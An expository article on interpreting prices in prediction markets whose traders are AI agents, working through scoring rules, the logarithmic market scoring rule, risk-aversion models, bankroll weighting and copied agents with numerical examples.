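# When betting markets among AI agents fail to show what the agents believe

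## What a market price is supposed to reveal

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The basic type is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if avian flu is confirmed in the United States by a set date. If that contract trades at 30 cents, most people will read the price as a 30% chance that this will happen. The Iowa Electronic Markets have long offered such contracts on elections, and users of commercial exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now trade on politics, sports and culture.

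The traders can be AI agents, which here means programs, usually built around a large language model, that can look up information, decide on a trade and place the order. When several agents are given money and a contract to trade, their trades set a price. That price can easily be mistaken for the agents' shared probability of the event.

Software of this sort has begun to reach ordinary investors. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in September that customers of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade Kalshi's event contracts. The customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and nothing runs until the customer approves them. A trade made this way follows the customer's rule and may not reflect any probability that the model behind the agent would assign. The brokerage Robinhood (2026)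 gave its agents more discretion, within limits that the customer sets, and said over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts since May (a count of accounts, not of agents betting on events).

In 2004, the economist Charles Manski asked what logical basis there was for reading a market price as a probability. He argued that when traders are indifferent to risk and disagree, the price only narrows down their average belief to a range. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that under more ordinary attitudes to risk, the price is usually close to the average belief. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) attributes the difference to assumptions about traders' preferences and behavior that may not hold in practice. Because those assumptions were about people, they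 do not automatically apply to AI agents.

### What one trade shows

An agent's credence is the probability it assigns to an event and acts on, which may differ from the probability it states when asked. An agent with credence c that buys one contract at a price of π dollars gains 1 − π if the event happens and loses π if it does not, so its expected profit is c(1 − π) − (1 − c)π = c − π. A seller receives π now and owes $1 if the event happens, so its expected profit is π − c. An agent that wants money therefore buys when the price is below its credence and sells when the price is above it. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.7 expects to make 10 cents on each contract it buys at 60 cents.

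When an agent buys at 60 cents, an onlooker can infer that its credence is above 0.6, but not how far above. Agents with credences of 0.61 and 0.99 would both buy.

The size of an order is a poor guide to the agent's credence. As Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out, a trader who is indifferent to risk stakes everything it has whenever the price differs from its belief at all. At a price below 0.61, such agents with credences of 0.61 and 0.99 would therefore place the same order if they had the same money. More cautious agents buy more as the gap between price and credence widens, but they also buy more when they are richer or less cautious. An order for 50 contracts could come from a cautious agent whose credence is far above the price, or from a less cautious one whose credence is only slightly above it. To infer the credence from the order, an observer has to know the agent's bankroll (the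 money it has available to bet with) and its attitude to risk.

### Three things a price might match

People who call a price "the market's probability" could mean any of three quantities. The mean credence is the unweighted average of the agents' credences. The pooled posterior is the probability a rational agent would hold if it had all the agents' private information. The true frequency is the rate at which events of the kind being bet on happen. A market is well calibrated if contracts trading at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time.

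*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses a coin example to distinguish the first two. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two agents estimate the probability that it will land heads tomorrow. Both start at 1/2, and each moves to 2/3 after seeing one flip land heads. If they saw the same flip, they have seen only one head between them, and the pooled posterior is 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads, and the pooled posterior is 3/4. Their credences are the same in both cases, so no formula that takes only the credences as input can get both right.

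The true frequency can differ from the other two if the agents' starting assumption is wrong. Suppose the mint makes only fair coins, but the agents still think every bias is equally likely and reason as before. Tomorrow's flip will land heads half the time, whatever they saw.

| What the agents saw | Mean credence | Pooled posterior | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flip, heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
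| Different flips, both heads | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Different flips, both heads, but every coin is fair | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A price of 67 cents is correct by every measure in the first row. In the other two rows, it matches only the mean credence. In the last row, a price of 75 cents would perfectly summarize the agents' information but be a bad forecast.

Neyman gives a more extreme case. Two agents each know one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the event is that the bits differ. Each agent alone can only assign the event a probability of 1/2, so a price of 50 cents would match their mean credence exactly, even though the two bits together determine the answer.

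On the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), each piece of evidence that is independent given the outcome shifts an agent's probability by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. If two agents start at 1/2 and each reach 2/3, each has seen evidence that doubles the odds. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the pooled odds are four to one, a probability of 4/5. The coin gives only 3/4 because the flips are evidence about the coin's bias and bear on tomorrow's flip only through it. The pooled answer for two agents at 2/3 can therefore be 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on how their evidence overlaps.

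Most work on real markets uses the third target. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) defines the true probability as the chance of victory given the information behind the market forecast just before the result. It distinguishes a market whose price converges on that number from one that only picks the winner. For example, a price of 60 cents on a candidate whose true chance is 95% nearly always points to the right winner, but it is 35 percentage points too low.

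*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) gives the usual good reasons to expect a busy market to be well calibrated. Traders who disagree with a price can profit by moving it, and prices can stay accurate even when many traders let their preferences influence their bets, because other traders set the price at the margin. It also cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' probabilities. This result favors markets, but it is also a reason not to read the price as a mean credence, since a price can only be more accurate than the average if it differs from it. A good calibration record is evidence that prices match how often events happen, but only weak evidence that they match the agents' mean credence.

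Calibration isn't guaranteed either. *Crowds Believe in You* notes that prices can underreact to news when traders hold different beliefs and have limited wealth. It also notes that randomly placed trades on Manifold, a play-money platform, moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets that had fewer traders. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which extracts forecasts of economic statistics from the real-money exchange Kalshi, warns that prices there can reflect compensation for risk, trading fees, the gap between buying and selling quotes, and outdated quotes. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) treats the whole history of prices and volumes as a noisy signal of the outcome, rather than treating the price as anyone's belief. That may be safer for a forecaster, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the agents think.

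### Two ways to make a price

In the first form of market, traders deal with one another. The market-clearing price is the price at which the number of contracts agents want to buy equals the number they want to sell. Most exchanges approach it through a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers and the exchange matches them, as in a stock market. The exchange takes no risk, and whatever one trader wins another loses.

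Chen and Pennock cite a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey that implies rational, risk-neutral traders in such a market should never trade, because each would infer that anyone willing to take the other side must know something. Real markets still have trading because some people trade for reasons other than expected profit, or trade badly. A small market made up only of careful agents lacks these traders, and it may also have too few participants for an agent to find anyone to trade with.

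The second form removes the need for a counterparty. An automated market maker always quotes a price, accepts any order at that price, and moves the quote by a fixed formula as agents trade. The standard one is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It sells one contract for each possible outcome. If q_i is the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold between them, and **q** is the list of these numbers, the total that traders have paid in depends on the cost function

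C(**q**) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

where the logarithm is the natural one. A trader whose order changes the holdings from **q** to **q′** pays C(**q′**) − C(**q**). The quoted price of outcome i is the slope of that function:

π_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

The prices of all outcomes sum to 1. The operator chooses a constant b, which sets how much each trade moves the price; the larger b is, the less the price moves. If an event has two outcomes and b = 100, the "yes" price starts at 50 cents. To push it to 90 cents, an agent must buy about 220 "yes" contracts. The price climbs as the agent buys, so it pays about $161 in total, an average of 73 cents each. With b = 10, the same move would take only 22 contracts. If the opening prices are equal, the operator can lose at most b log m, where m is the number of outcomes, which is about $69 in the example with b = 100. This loss is in effect a subsidy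 to whoever brings information, and it gives even a rational, risk-neutral agent a reason to take part.

A clearing price combines opinions by balancing all the orders at once, while the LMSR trades with agents one at a time. If each agent can move the LMSR's quote to its own credence and learns nothing from the others, the final quote is the credence of whoever traded last.

### When honest reporting pays

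Scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, explain why an agent would move the LMSR quote to its credence and stop there. Some scoring rules reward dishonesty. In Neyman's example, a forecaster thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and her pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that arrives. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports honestly, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual credence gives the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper. An agent with credence c that reports r has an expected score of c log r + (1 − c) log(1 − r), which is greatest at r = c.

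*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turns a scoring rule, which pays one forecaster for a report, into a market. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one if they agree to pay the previous reporter's score. Each agent therefore receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced. Since the agent cannot change the old report, its best choice is the same as if it were the only forecaster.

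In the earlier example, with b = 100, an agent with a credence of 0.9 that moves the quote from 50 to 90 cents gains about $59 if the event happens and loses about $161 if it does not, for an expected profit of $36.81. Its expected profit is lower if it stops at 80 cents ($33.14) or goes on to 95 cents ($34.74).

The result depends on three conditions. The first is that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its expected profit. Hanson observes that changing the estimate further can mean taking on more risk, and that everyone would eventually rather stop. A shortage of money has a similar effect. In the example, an agent with $100 would run out when the quote reached about 82 cents. Experiments can measure how cautiously AI agents bet.

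For the price to reveal what an agent believes, the agent must also trade only once, or behave as if it did. Chen and Pennock note that an agent with a second turn might bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, then profit from the traders it misled. In a double auction, a trader who alone holds some information earns more by revealing it slowly. Whether AI agents in repeated markets plan this way is an empirical question that logs of their trades can help answer.

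Finally, the agent must have no outside stake, meaning nothing to gain or lose from the event or the price apart from its bets. Hanson points out that choices depend on probabilities and values jointly, so if an agent's money is worth more to it in one outcome than in another, an observer cannot in general separate what it believes from what it wants by looking at its bets alone. An experimenter can give an agent such a stake and see whether its bets shift.

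### Attitudes to risk

Theorists describe an agent's caution with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible size of its bankroll. The agent picks the bet with the highest expected utility. Under log utility, the value is the logarithm of the bankroll, so doubling the bankroll adds as much utility as halving it removes. Gamblers know the strategy of maximizing expected log utility as Kelly betting.

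Log utility belongs to a larger family, constant relative risk aversion, in which a number γ measures caution. An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent to risk, one with γ = 1 has log utility, and higher values mean more caution. The utility of a bankroll y is y^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log y when γ = 1. If a coin toss would leave an agent with either $50 or $200, the agent would value the toss at $125 with γ = 0, $100 with γ = 1 and $80 with γ = 2. Whatever the value of γ, the agent bets in proportion to its bankroll.

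Under constant absolute risk aversion, the size of an agent's bet does not depend on its bankroll. The agent's utility is −exp(−ry), where y is its wealth and r measures its caution. An agent with $10,000 buys as many contracts as one with $100 if they have the same credence and the same r, provided both can afford them.

### Two agents who disagree

In a simple example, two agents trade one binary contract. Agent A has a credence of 0.9 and agent B has a credence of 0.5. They start with equal bankrolls, neither has an outside stake, and neither changes its mind after seeing the other trade.

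If agent A's credence is 0.9 and agent B's is 0.5, their mean credence is 0.7. Their pooled posterior depends on their priors and the evidence each has seen. If both started at 0.5 and only A has found any evidence, the pooled posterior is 0.9. If B has seen all of A's evidence and also a good reason to disregard it, the pooled posterior is 0.5. If both started at 0.3 and then found evidence that is independent given the outcome, it is about 0.95, higher than either credence. The two credences also don't determine the true frequency, which is a fact about the world.

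If A and B trade only with each other, the price must fall between 50 and 90 cents, because both want to buy below that range and both want to sell above it. The price therefore cannot reach a pooled posterior of 0.95. Where it settles within the range depends on how many contracts each agent wants at each price, which their credences alone do not determine.

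## How attitudes to risk move the price

Agents A and B have credences of 0.9 and 0.5, and the price settles between these values at a point that depends on how cautious each agent is. If their bankrolls are equal, the price can be anywhere from 50 to 75 cents under the standard models of risk, even though their mean credence stays at 0.7.

In the models of a clearing price, each agent chooses its order as if the order could not move the price. This assumption is reasonable when there are many agents, but it is a simplification in a market of two, where either agent could get a better price by ordering less.

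### Risk-neutral agents with fixed budgets

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) analyzed a large population of risk-neutral traders who disagree. Each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to its credence. Traders whose credence is above the price π spend their whole budget on "yes" contracts, and those whose credence is below π spend it all on "no" contracts. A "no" contract costs 1 − π and pays $1 if the event does not happen, so buying one is the same bet as selling a "yes" contract.

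Suppose a share s of the money belongs to traders with credences above π. For every dollar in the market, they buy s/π "yes" contracts, and the other traders buy (1 − s)/(1 − π) "no" contracts. Each "yes" contract needs a "no" contract on the other side, so the market clears only if

s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π)

which simplifies to s = π. In other words, the price equals the share of the money that belongs to traders with credences above it. At a price of 33 cents, a third of the money is above the price and two thirds is below, so the price is the 67th percentile of the credences.

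This determines how much money is on each side of the price, but not how far the credences are from it. The mean credence is lowest if the traders above the price are only just above it and everyone else has a credence of 0, which gives a mean of about π². It is highest if the traders above the price are certain of the event and everyone else is just below the price, which gives π + (1 − π)π, or 2π − π². At a price of 50 cents, the mean credence could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The range is narrower when the price is near 0 or 1. At 95 cents, it is about 0.90 to 1.

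In the running example, the price is 50 cents. If A and B each had $100 and the price were 60 cents, A would buy 167 "yes" contracts and B would buy 250 "no" contracts, so the price would have to fall. Purchases can balance only at 50 cents, where A wants 200 contracts and B, whose credence equals the price, is indifferent to how much it bets. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) treats small markets this way, letting the indifferent agent invest any amount. The price would still be 50 cents if A were certain of the event (a mean credence of 0.75), or if B were certain it wouldn't happen and A's credence were only 0.51 (a mean of about 0.25).

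A market like this works much like a vote. If all agents have equal bankrolls, the price is above 50 cents when most of them think the event is more likely than not, however confident they are. Airiau and colleagues prove several such equivalences between markets and elections.

Letting the traders learn from the price may not help. Manski shows that the price stays the same if traders revise their credences toward it without crossing it, because each trader stays on the same side of the bet.

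### Log utility and the mean credence

Under log utility, an agent bets only part of its bankroll, and the size of the bet reflects how far its credence is from the price. Suppose an agent with bankroll w and credence c buys x contracts at price π. It will have w + x(1 − π) if the event happens and w − xπ if it does not, so it chooses x to maximize

c log(w + x(1 − π)) + (1 − c) log(w − xπ)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to x is zero:

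c(1 − π)/(w + x(1 − π)) = (1 − c)π/(w − xπ)

Multiplying out and solving for x gives

x = w(c − π)/(π(1 − π))

A negative x means the agent sells. The market clears when the orders sum to zero. If all bankrolls are equal, w/(π(1 − π)) is the same for every agent, so the gaps c − π must sum to zero, which makes π the mean credence. If bankrolls differ, richer agents' credences get more weight in the mean. Gjerstad (2004, *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz independently derived this result in reply to Manski.

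For A and B, the price is 70 cents. With $100 each, A buys about 95 contracts from B. A risks $67 on the event, and B risks $29 against it.

Straight-line demand is a convenient assumption that applied work sometimes starts from. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* assumes that each trader's order is proportional to the gap between the trader's credence and the price. The price is then a weighted average of credences, but the paper calls this a benchmark that need not hold in every market.

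Agents can change the price by learning from it. If every agent moves its credence the same fraction of the way toward the price, the price remains the mean of the original credences. But if B moves halfway and A doesn't move at all, the price rises from 70 to about 77 cents. The price is still the mean of the agents' current credences, but agents that moved less have had more influence on it.

### Other attitudes to risk

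The same method works for any level of constant relative risk aversion γ above zero. Let k be the ratio of what the agent will have if the event happens to what it will have if it does not. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives

k = [ (c/(1 − c)) / (π/(1 − π)) ]^(1/γ)

This is the ratio of the agent's odds to the odds implied by the price, raised to the power 1/γ. A more cautious agent keeps k closer to 1, which means that less of its money depends on the event. The order that produces this ratio is

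x = w(k − 1)/(1 − π + πk)

which is Gjerstad's demand formula in a shorter notation. With equal bankrolls, A and B trade at the price that solves

(k_A − 1)/(1 − π + πk_A) + (k_B − 1)/(1 − π + πk_B) = 0

For γ = 2, the solution is about 0.724. This price implies odds of 2.618 to 1, while A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so k is √(9/2.618) = 1.854 for A and √(1/2.618) = 0.618 for B. With $100 each, A wants to buy 53 contracts and B wants to sell 53, which confirms the solution.

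Constant absolute risk aversion gives a simpler formula. An agent with caution r orders

x = (1/r) × (log-odds of c − log-odds of π)

If r is the same for both agents, it cancels when the orders sum to zero, and the log-odds of the price are the average of the agents' log-odds. A's log-odds are log 9 and B's are 0, so the average is log 3. That corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a price of 75 cents.

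| Attitude to risk | Price | Contracts A buys from B, with $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral with fixed budgets (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 200 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.659 | 141 |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 0.70 | 95 |
| γ = 2 | 0.724 | 53 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (r = 0.01) | 0.75 | 110 |

As γ grows, the price under constant relative risk aversion also approaches 75 cents, because very cautious agents place small bets and the two families behave alike when bets are small.

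*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) proves the log-odds result for a general class of markets. When agents differ in r, each one's weight in the average is 1/r, so less risk-averse agents count for more. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) also finds that, in at least some cases, the price matches the logarithmic opinion pool, a standard formula for combining experts' probabilities by averaging their logarithms.

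A price that averages log-odds still differs from the pooled posterior. If A and B both started at 0.5 and their evidence is independent given the outcome, the pooled posterior is 0.9, but the price is 0.75.

### Which way the price is off

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that, when all agents have the same bankroll and the same utility function, log utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the mean credence for every set of credences. Other utility functions can give the mean only for particular sets.

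The proof considers agents who disagree only slightly. For the price to equal the mean credence whatever the mean is, an agent's order must rise linearly with its credence near the price. If the relationship is curved, orders from agents with credences above the price do not quite balance those from agents below it. The curvature depends on the utility function u through its absolute risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, and its absolute prudence, P = −u‴/u″, which describes how strongly a change in risk affects the agent's decisions. At price π, the curvature has the same sign as (1 − 2π)(P − 2A). It is zero at every price only if P = 2A, and solving that equation for u gives the logarithm.

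The same expression gives the direction of the error when the credences are symmetric around their mean, as 0.9 and 0.5 are around 0.7. The price is then at or above the mean credence whenever

(1/2 − mean credence) × (P − 2A) ≥ 0

and at or below it when the sign is reversed. With constant relative risk aversion and wealth y, A is γ/y and P is (γ + 1)/y, so P is greater than 2A exactly when γ is below 1. In that case, the price lies between the mean credence and one half. Likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive, a pattern known as the favorite-longshot bias. If γ is above 1, the price is further from one half than the mean credence is. Constant absolute risk aversion has the same effect, because P and A are then equal. Gjerstad had already proved most of this for constant relative risk aversion, but for γ between 0 and 0.5 he had only numerical evidence.

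"Too cheap" here means priced below the agents' mean credence, which may itself be inaccurate. Bettors' attitudes to risk are therefore only one possible explanation for the favorite-longshot bias that researchers find in real markets.

In the running example, bold agents come close to betting everything, and at 70 cents $100 buys at most 143 "yes" contracts but 333 "no" contracts. B can therefore buy more contracts than A, which lowers the price. Cautious agents bet far less than they could, and their orders depend more on the gap in log-odds between their beliefs and the price. On that scale, A's belief of 0.9 is 1.35 from the price of 0.7 and B's belief of 0.5 is only 0.85 from it, so A places the larger order and the price rises.

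### Exceptions

If the agents share the same attitude to risk and their credences are symmetric around one half, such as 0.1 and 0.9, the price is 50 cents whatever that attitude is, provided that only one price clears the market. According to He and Treich, this is because "yes" and "no" are then interchangeable, so the two contracts must have the same price. An experimenter who tested only such cases would always find that the price matched the mean credence, but would learn nothing about whether it does so in other cases.

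This symmetry breaks when the agents' attitudes to risk differ. Suppose both agents have constant absolute risk aversion, but the agent who believes 0.9 is three times as cautious as the agent who believes 0.1. The price is then 25 cents. If the agent who believes 0.1 is three times as cautious instead, the price is 75 cents. In the running example, making B three times as cautious as A raises the price from 75 cents to about 84, and making A three times as cautious as B lowers it to about 63.

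The rule about direction also fails when the credences are not symmetric around their mean. He and Treich give an example in which three quarters of the agents have a credence of 0.1 and the rest have a credence of 0.9, so the mean is 0.3. With γ = 0.5, a symmetric spread would put the price above the mean, but here the price is 27.2 cents. With γ = 2, it is exactly 30 cents, even though the agents do not have log utility. The price is 25 cents if the agents are risk neutral with fixed budgets, and also if they have constant absolute risk aversion. So someone who knows only that the agents are less risk-averse than log utility implies can't tell which way to correct the price.

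Sometimes more than one price clears the market. In another of their examples, two agents with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 have quadratic utility, which makes them more cautious as they get richer. The market can clear at about 24, 50 or 76 cents. A market can't have several clearing prices if agents become less cautious as they get richer, as under constant relative risk aversion, or if wealth doesn't affect their caution, as under constant absolute risk aversion.

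The choice of contracts also affects the price. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes. Two agents both have credence 0.5 in the first, but one has credences of 0.1 and 0.4 in the second and third, while the other has 0.4 and 0.1. In a market with a separate contract for each outcome and agents with the same constant absolute risk aversion, He and Treich's formula gives a price of about 56 cents for the first outcome. If the market offers only a binary contract on the first outcome, the price is 50 cents. Log utility avoids this problem because each outcome's price is then the mean credence in that outcome.

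### How large the gaps are in practice

Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated how much the price differs from the mean credence when credences are spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points. For risk-averse traders, the price was typically within a percentage point of the mean. Doubling the range made the gaps larger, but they stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion, especially at prices between 20 and 80 cents. Most demand curves are close to straight when credences are within 10 to 20 points of the price, so the exact attitude to risk makes little difference in that range.

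Gjerstad reached a similar conclusion for credences that cluster around a single peak. In five such distributions, the price was within 0.8 cents of the mean credence when γ was between 0.68 and 0.97, a range that economists had previously estimated from data on people.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out what spread of credences could produce both numbers if traders thought like the public. Across seven attitudes to risk and three shapes of distribution, the implied mean credence ranged only from 0.542 to 0.586, with the highest values in Manski's risk-neutral case. However, this was an easy test because the price was so close to 50 cents.

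Wolfers and Zitzewitz have weaker evidence on people's actual attitudes to risk. They compared prices on American football games with about 1.4 million probabilities from an online contest, after dropping contestants who often answered 0 or 1. Prices tended to be further from 50 cents than the average answer was from 0.5, and γ = 5 fitted best. A comparison of stock option prices with a consumer survey suggested a γ of 1 or 2. In both cases, the people who gave the probabilities may not have been the people who set the prices, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz say this is not a robust way to measure risk aversion. The evidence still counts against Manski's model as a description of those markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call the model a worst case, and Manski had presented it as an illustration to apply cautiously.

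They expect larger gaps when prices are near 0 or 1, when credences are widely dispersed or fall into two camps, when something constrains trading, or when traders are unusually willing to take risks. The running example has two camps 40 points apart, yet the price stays within about 4 points of the mean credence for γ between 0.5 and 2. Raising A's credence from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the gaps much larger. The mean credence is 0.745, but the price is 67 cents for γ = 0.5, 82 cents for γ = 2 and 91 cents for constant absolute risk aversion. A small market of AI agents could easily have gaps this large if one agent is nearly certain.

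### Prices from an automated market maker

If the agents in an LMSR market are risk-neutral, have enough money, and consider only their current trade, the final price matches the credence of whoever traded last. It is therefore 90 cents if A trades last and 50 cents if B does. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which describes an LMSR market for AI traders, uses the term "myopically optimal price" for the price that such an agent aims for.

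Giving A and B more turns doesn't help. A buys contracts to push the quote from 50 to 90 cents, and B sells the same number to push it back. Both expect to profit every time, so with unlimited money they would go on forever. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that the price in this case oscillates and never converges. The market maker ends each round where it began, so A and B are in effect betting with each other at about 73 cents, the average price along the way.

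One remedy is for agents to learn from the quote. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy et al., 2014) considers risk-neutral agents who have each seen a private sample of the same size and treat the current quote as a summary of the earlier samples. Each new agent moves the quote by less than the one before, and the final quote is a simple average of the agents' estimates and the opening price. Each agent needs to know how many trades came before its own, so the market should publish the count.

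Caution has a similar effect even if the agents learn nothing. Take an agent with constant absolute risk aversion r. Buying x contracts raises the log-odds of the quote by x/b. The more contracts the agent holds, the less it will pay for another, and it stops buying when

log-odds of c − rx = log-odds of the old quote + x/b

Solving for x shows that the agent moves the quote's log-odds a fraction 1/(1 + rb) of the way from the old quote to its own credence. Abernethy et al. prove this for a more general version of the LMSR. If r = 0.01 and b = 100, the fraction is one half, so A moves the quote from 50 to 75 cents. A risk-neutral agent with a credence of 0.75 would have left the same quote. *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* shows that this ambiguity is general, because a risk-averse agent that considers only its current trade leaves the quote strictly between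 the old quote and its credence.

Abernethy et al. show that when such an agent returns to trade, it behaves like a new agent whose log-odds are lower by r for each contract it already holds. Trading therefore converges, and the final log-odds are a weighted average of the agents' log-odds, each with weight 1/r, and the opening quote's, with weight b. The table gives the results for A and B when r = 0.01 and the opening quote is 50 cents.

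| b | One trade each, B last | One trade each, A last | Repeated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.881 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.546 |

With a small b, the order of trading matters a lot if each agent trades only once, but repeated trading brings the price close to the 75 cents that the agents would reach without a market maker. The order hardly matters when b is large, but the price barely moves from its opening value. An operator who sees a final price of 55 cents can't tell from that alone whether the agents are unsure or whether b is too large for agents this cautious.

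Yu and colleagues prove that under constant absolute risk aversion, the order of trading doesn't affect the final price, as long as every agent keeps getting turns. Under constant relative risk aversion the order can affect it, because an agent's early trades change how much it has to bet later. In their example with two traders and three outcomes, changing who went first made almost no difference when relative risk aversion was 0.5. When it was 0.3 and the traders had unequal bankrolls, one price changed by nearly 4 cents. With many traders who arrive at random, the effect of the order disappears.

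Sethi and Vaughan's simulations in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (2016) show that, for a range of risk-averse preferences, the final price is close to a weighted average of the traders' credences and the opening price. Each trader's weight is its budget, and the opening price's weight is the most the market maker can lose. In one of their examples, two traders with γ = 2, equal budgets and credences of 0.2 and 0.9 face an LMSR that opens at 60 cents. The price settles at 59 cents if the pessimist goes first and 58 if the optimist does, while the mean credence is 0.55. The operator knows its own opening price and maximum loss, so it can remove their effect and estimate the traders' budget-weighted mean credence. The traders' final holdings are a less reliable guide to who believes what, because a trader that bought early, when the price was low, can end up with more contracts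 than one with the same budget and a higher credence.

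## How bankrolls weight some agents over others

In Sethi and Vaughan's simulations, each trader's budget set its weight in the final price. Bankrolls play the same role when agents with log utility trade with one another and there is no market maker, because doubling an agent's bankroll doubles its order. If agent i has bankroll w_i and credence c_i, the price is the average of the credences, weighted by bankroll:

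π = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock derive this formula in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) by requiring that the winners collect exactly what all the agents staked.

Agent A has a credence of 0.9 and agent B has a credence of 0.5. With equal bankrolls, they trade at 70 cents. If A has $300 and B has $100, the price is (300 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5)/400, or 80 cents, although their mean credence is still 0.7.

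He and Treich give a formula for the gap:

price − mean credence = Cov(credence, bankroll) / mean bankroll

The covariance is the average, across agents, of each agent's distance from the mean credence times its distance from the mean bankroll. A is 0.2 above the mean credence and $100 above the mean bankroll of $200. B is 0.2 below and $100 below. Both products are 20, so the covariance is also 20. Dividing it by the mean bankroll gives a gap of 20/200, or 10 cents.

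Unequal bankrolls don't move the price away from the mean credence if bankrolls and credences are uncorrelated. That may be roughly true in a large market. It can't be true of two agents who disagree and have different bankrolls, and in a market of five or ten agents some correlation will usually arise by chance. An observer who knows only that the optimists are richer can at least tell that the price is above the mean credence.

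The effect of a larger bankroll also depends on attitudes to risk.

| Attitude to risk | Price with equal bankrolls | Price if A has three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral with fixed budgets (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.775 |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| γ = 2 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Money matters most in the first row. In the last row it doesn't matter at all, provided both agents can afford their bets.

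Many bettors stake less than the Kelly amount. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an AI trading agent that stakes a quarter of it, because the probability the agent uses is itself an estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that an agent staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount has the same effect on the price as a full Kelly bettor with λ times the bankroll. If A bet a quarter of the Kelly amount and B bet all of it, their $100 bankrolls would count as $25 and $100, and the price would be 58 cents.

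### Copies of an agent

AI agents are easy to copy, so the number of agents in a market may not indicate the number of opinions. Suppose A gives an event a 90% chance and B gives it 50%, and the price is 70 cents when they trade with equal bankrolls. If ten copies of A trade against B, each with its own bankroll equal to B's, the price is (10 × 0.9 + 0.5)/11, or 86.4 cents. If the ten copies split a single bankroll equal to B's, each orders a tenth as much as A did, and the price stays at 70 cents.

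Which of these prices equals the mean credence depends on whether each copy counts as a separate agent. If it does, the mean is 0.864, and the price matches it only when each copy has its own money. Counting the copies as one agent gives a mean of 0.7, which the price matches only when they share money. This second mean is more useful for a forecast, because ten copies that have seen the same evidence add no more to the pooled posterior than one does. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues gave each copy of a model its own $100. Going from 5 copies to 40 did not make the market more accurate, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

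If agents have constant absolute risk aversion, copying an agent increases its influence on the price even when the copies share one bankroll. Each copy places an order of the same size however little money it has, so ten copies of A move the price from 75 to 88 cents, as long as they can afford the contracts.

If agents have log utility, whoever funds them sets their weights. An agent's owner can raise its weight by depositing more money. On a platform that gives every new account a starting balance, the owner can do this for free by opening more accounts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews research on artificial prediction markets, which are simulated markets made up entirely of software traders and built to produce a probability. The earliest designs represent each trader as just a budget and a simple betting function, so the designer explicitly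 chooses the budget.

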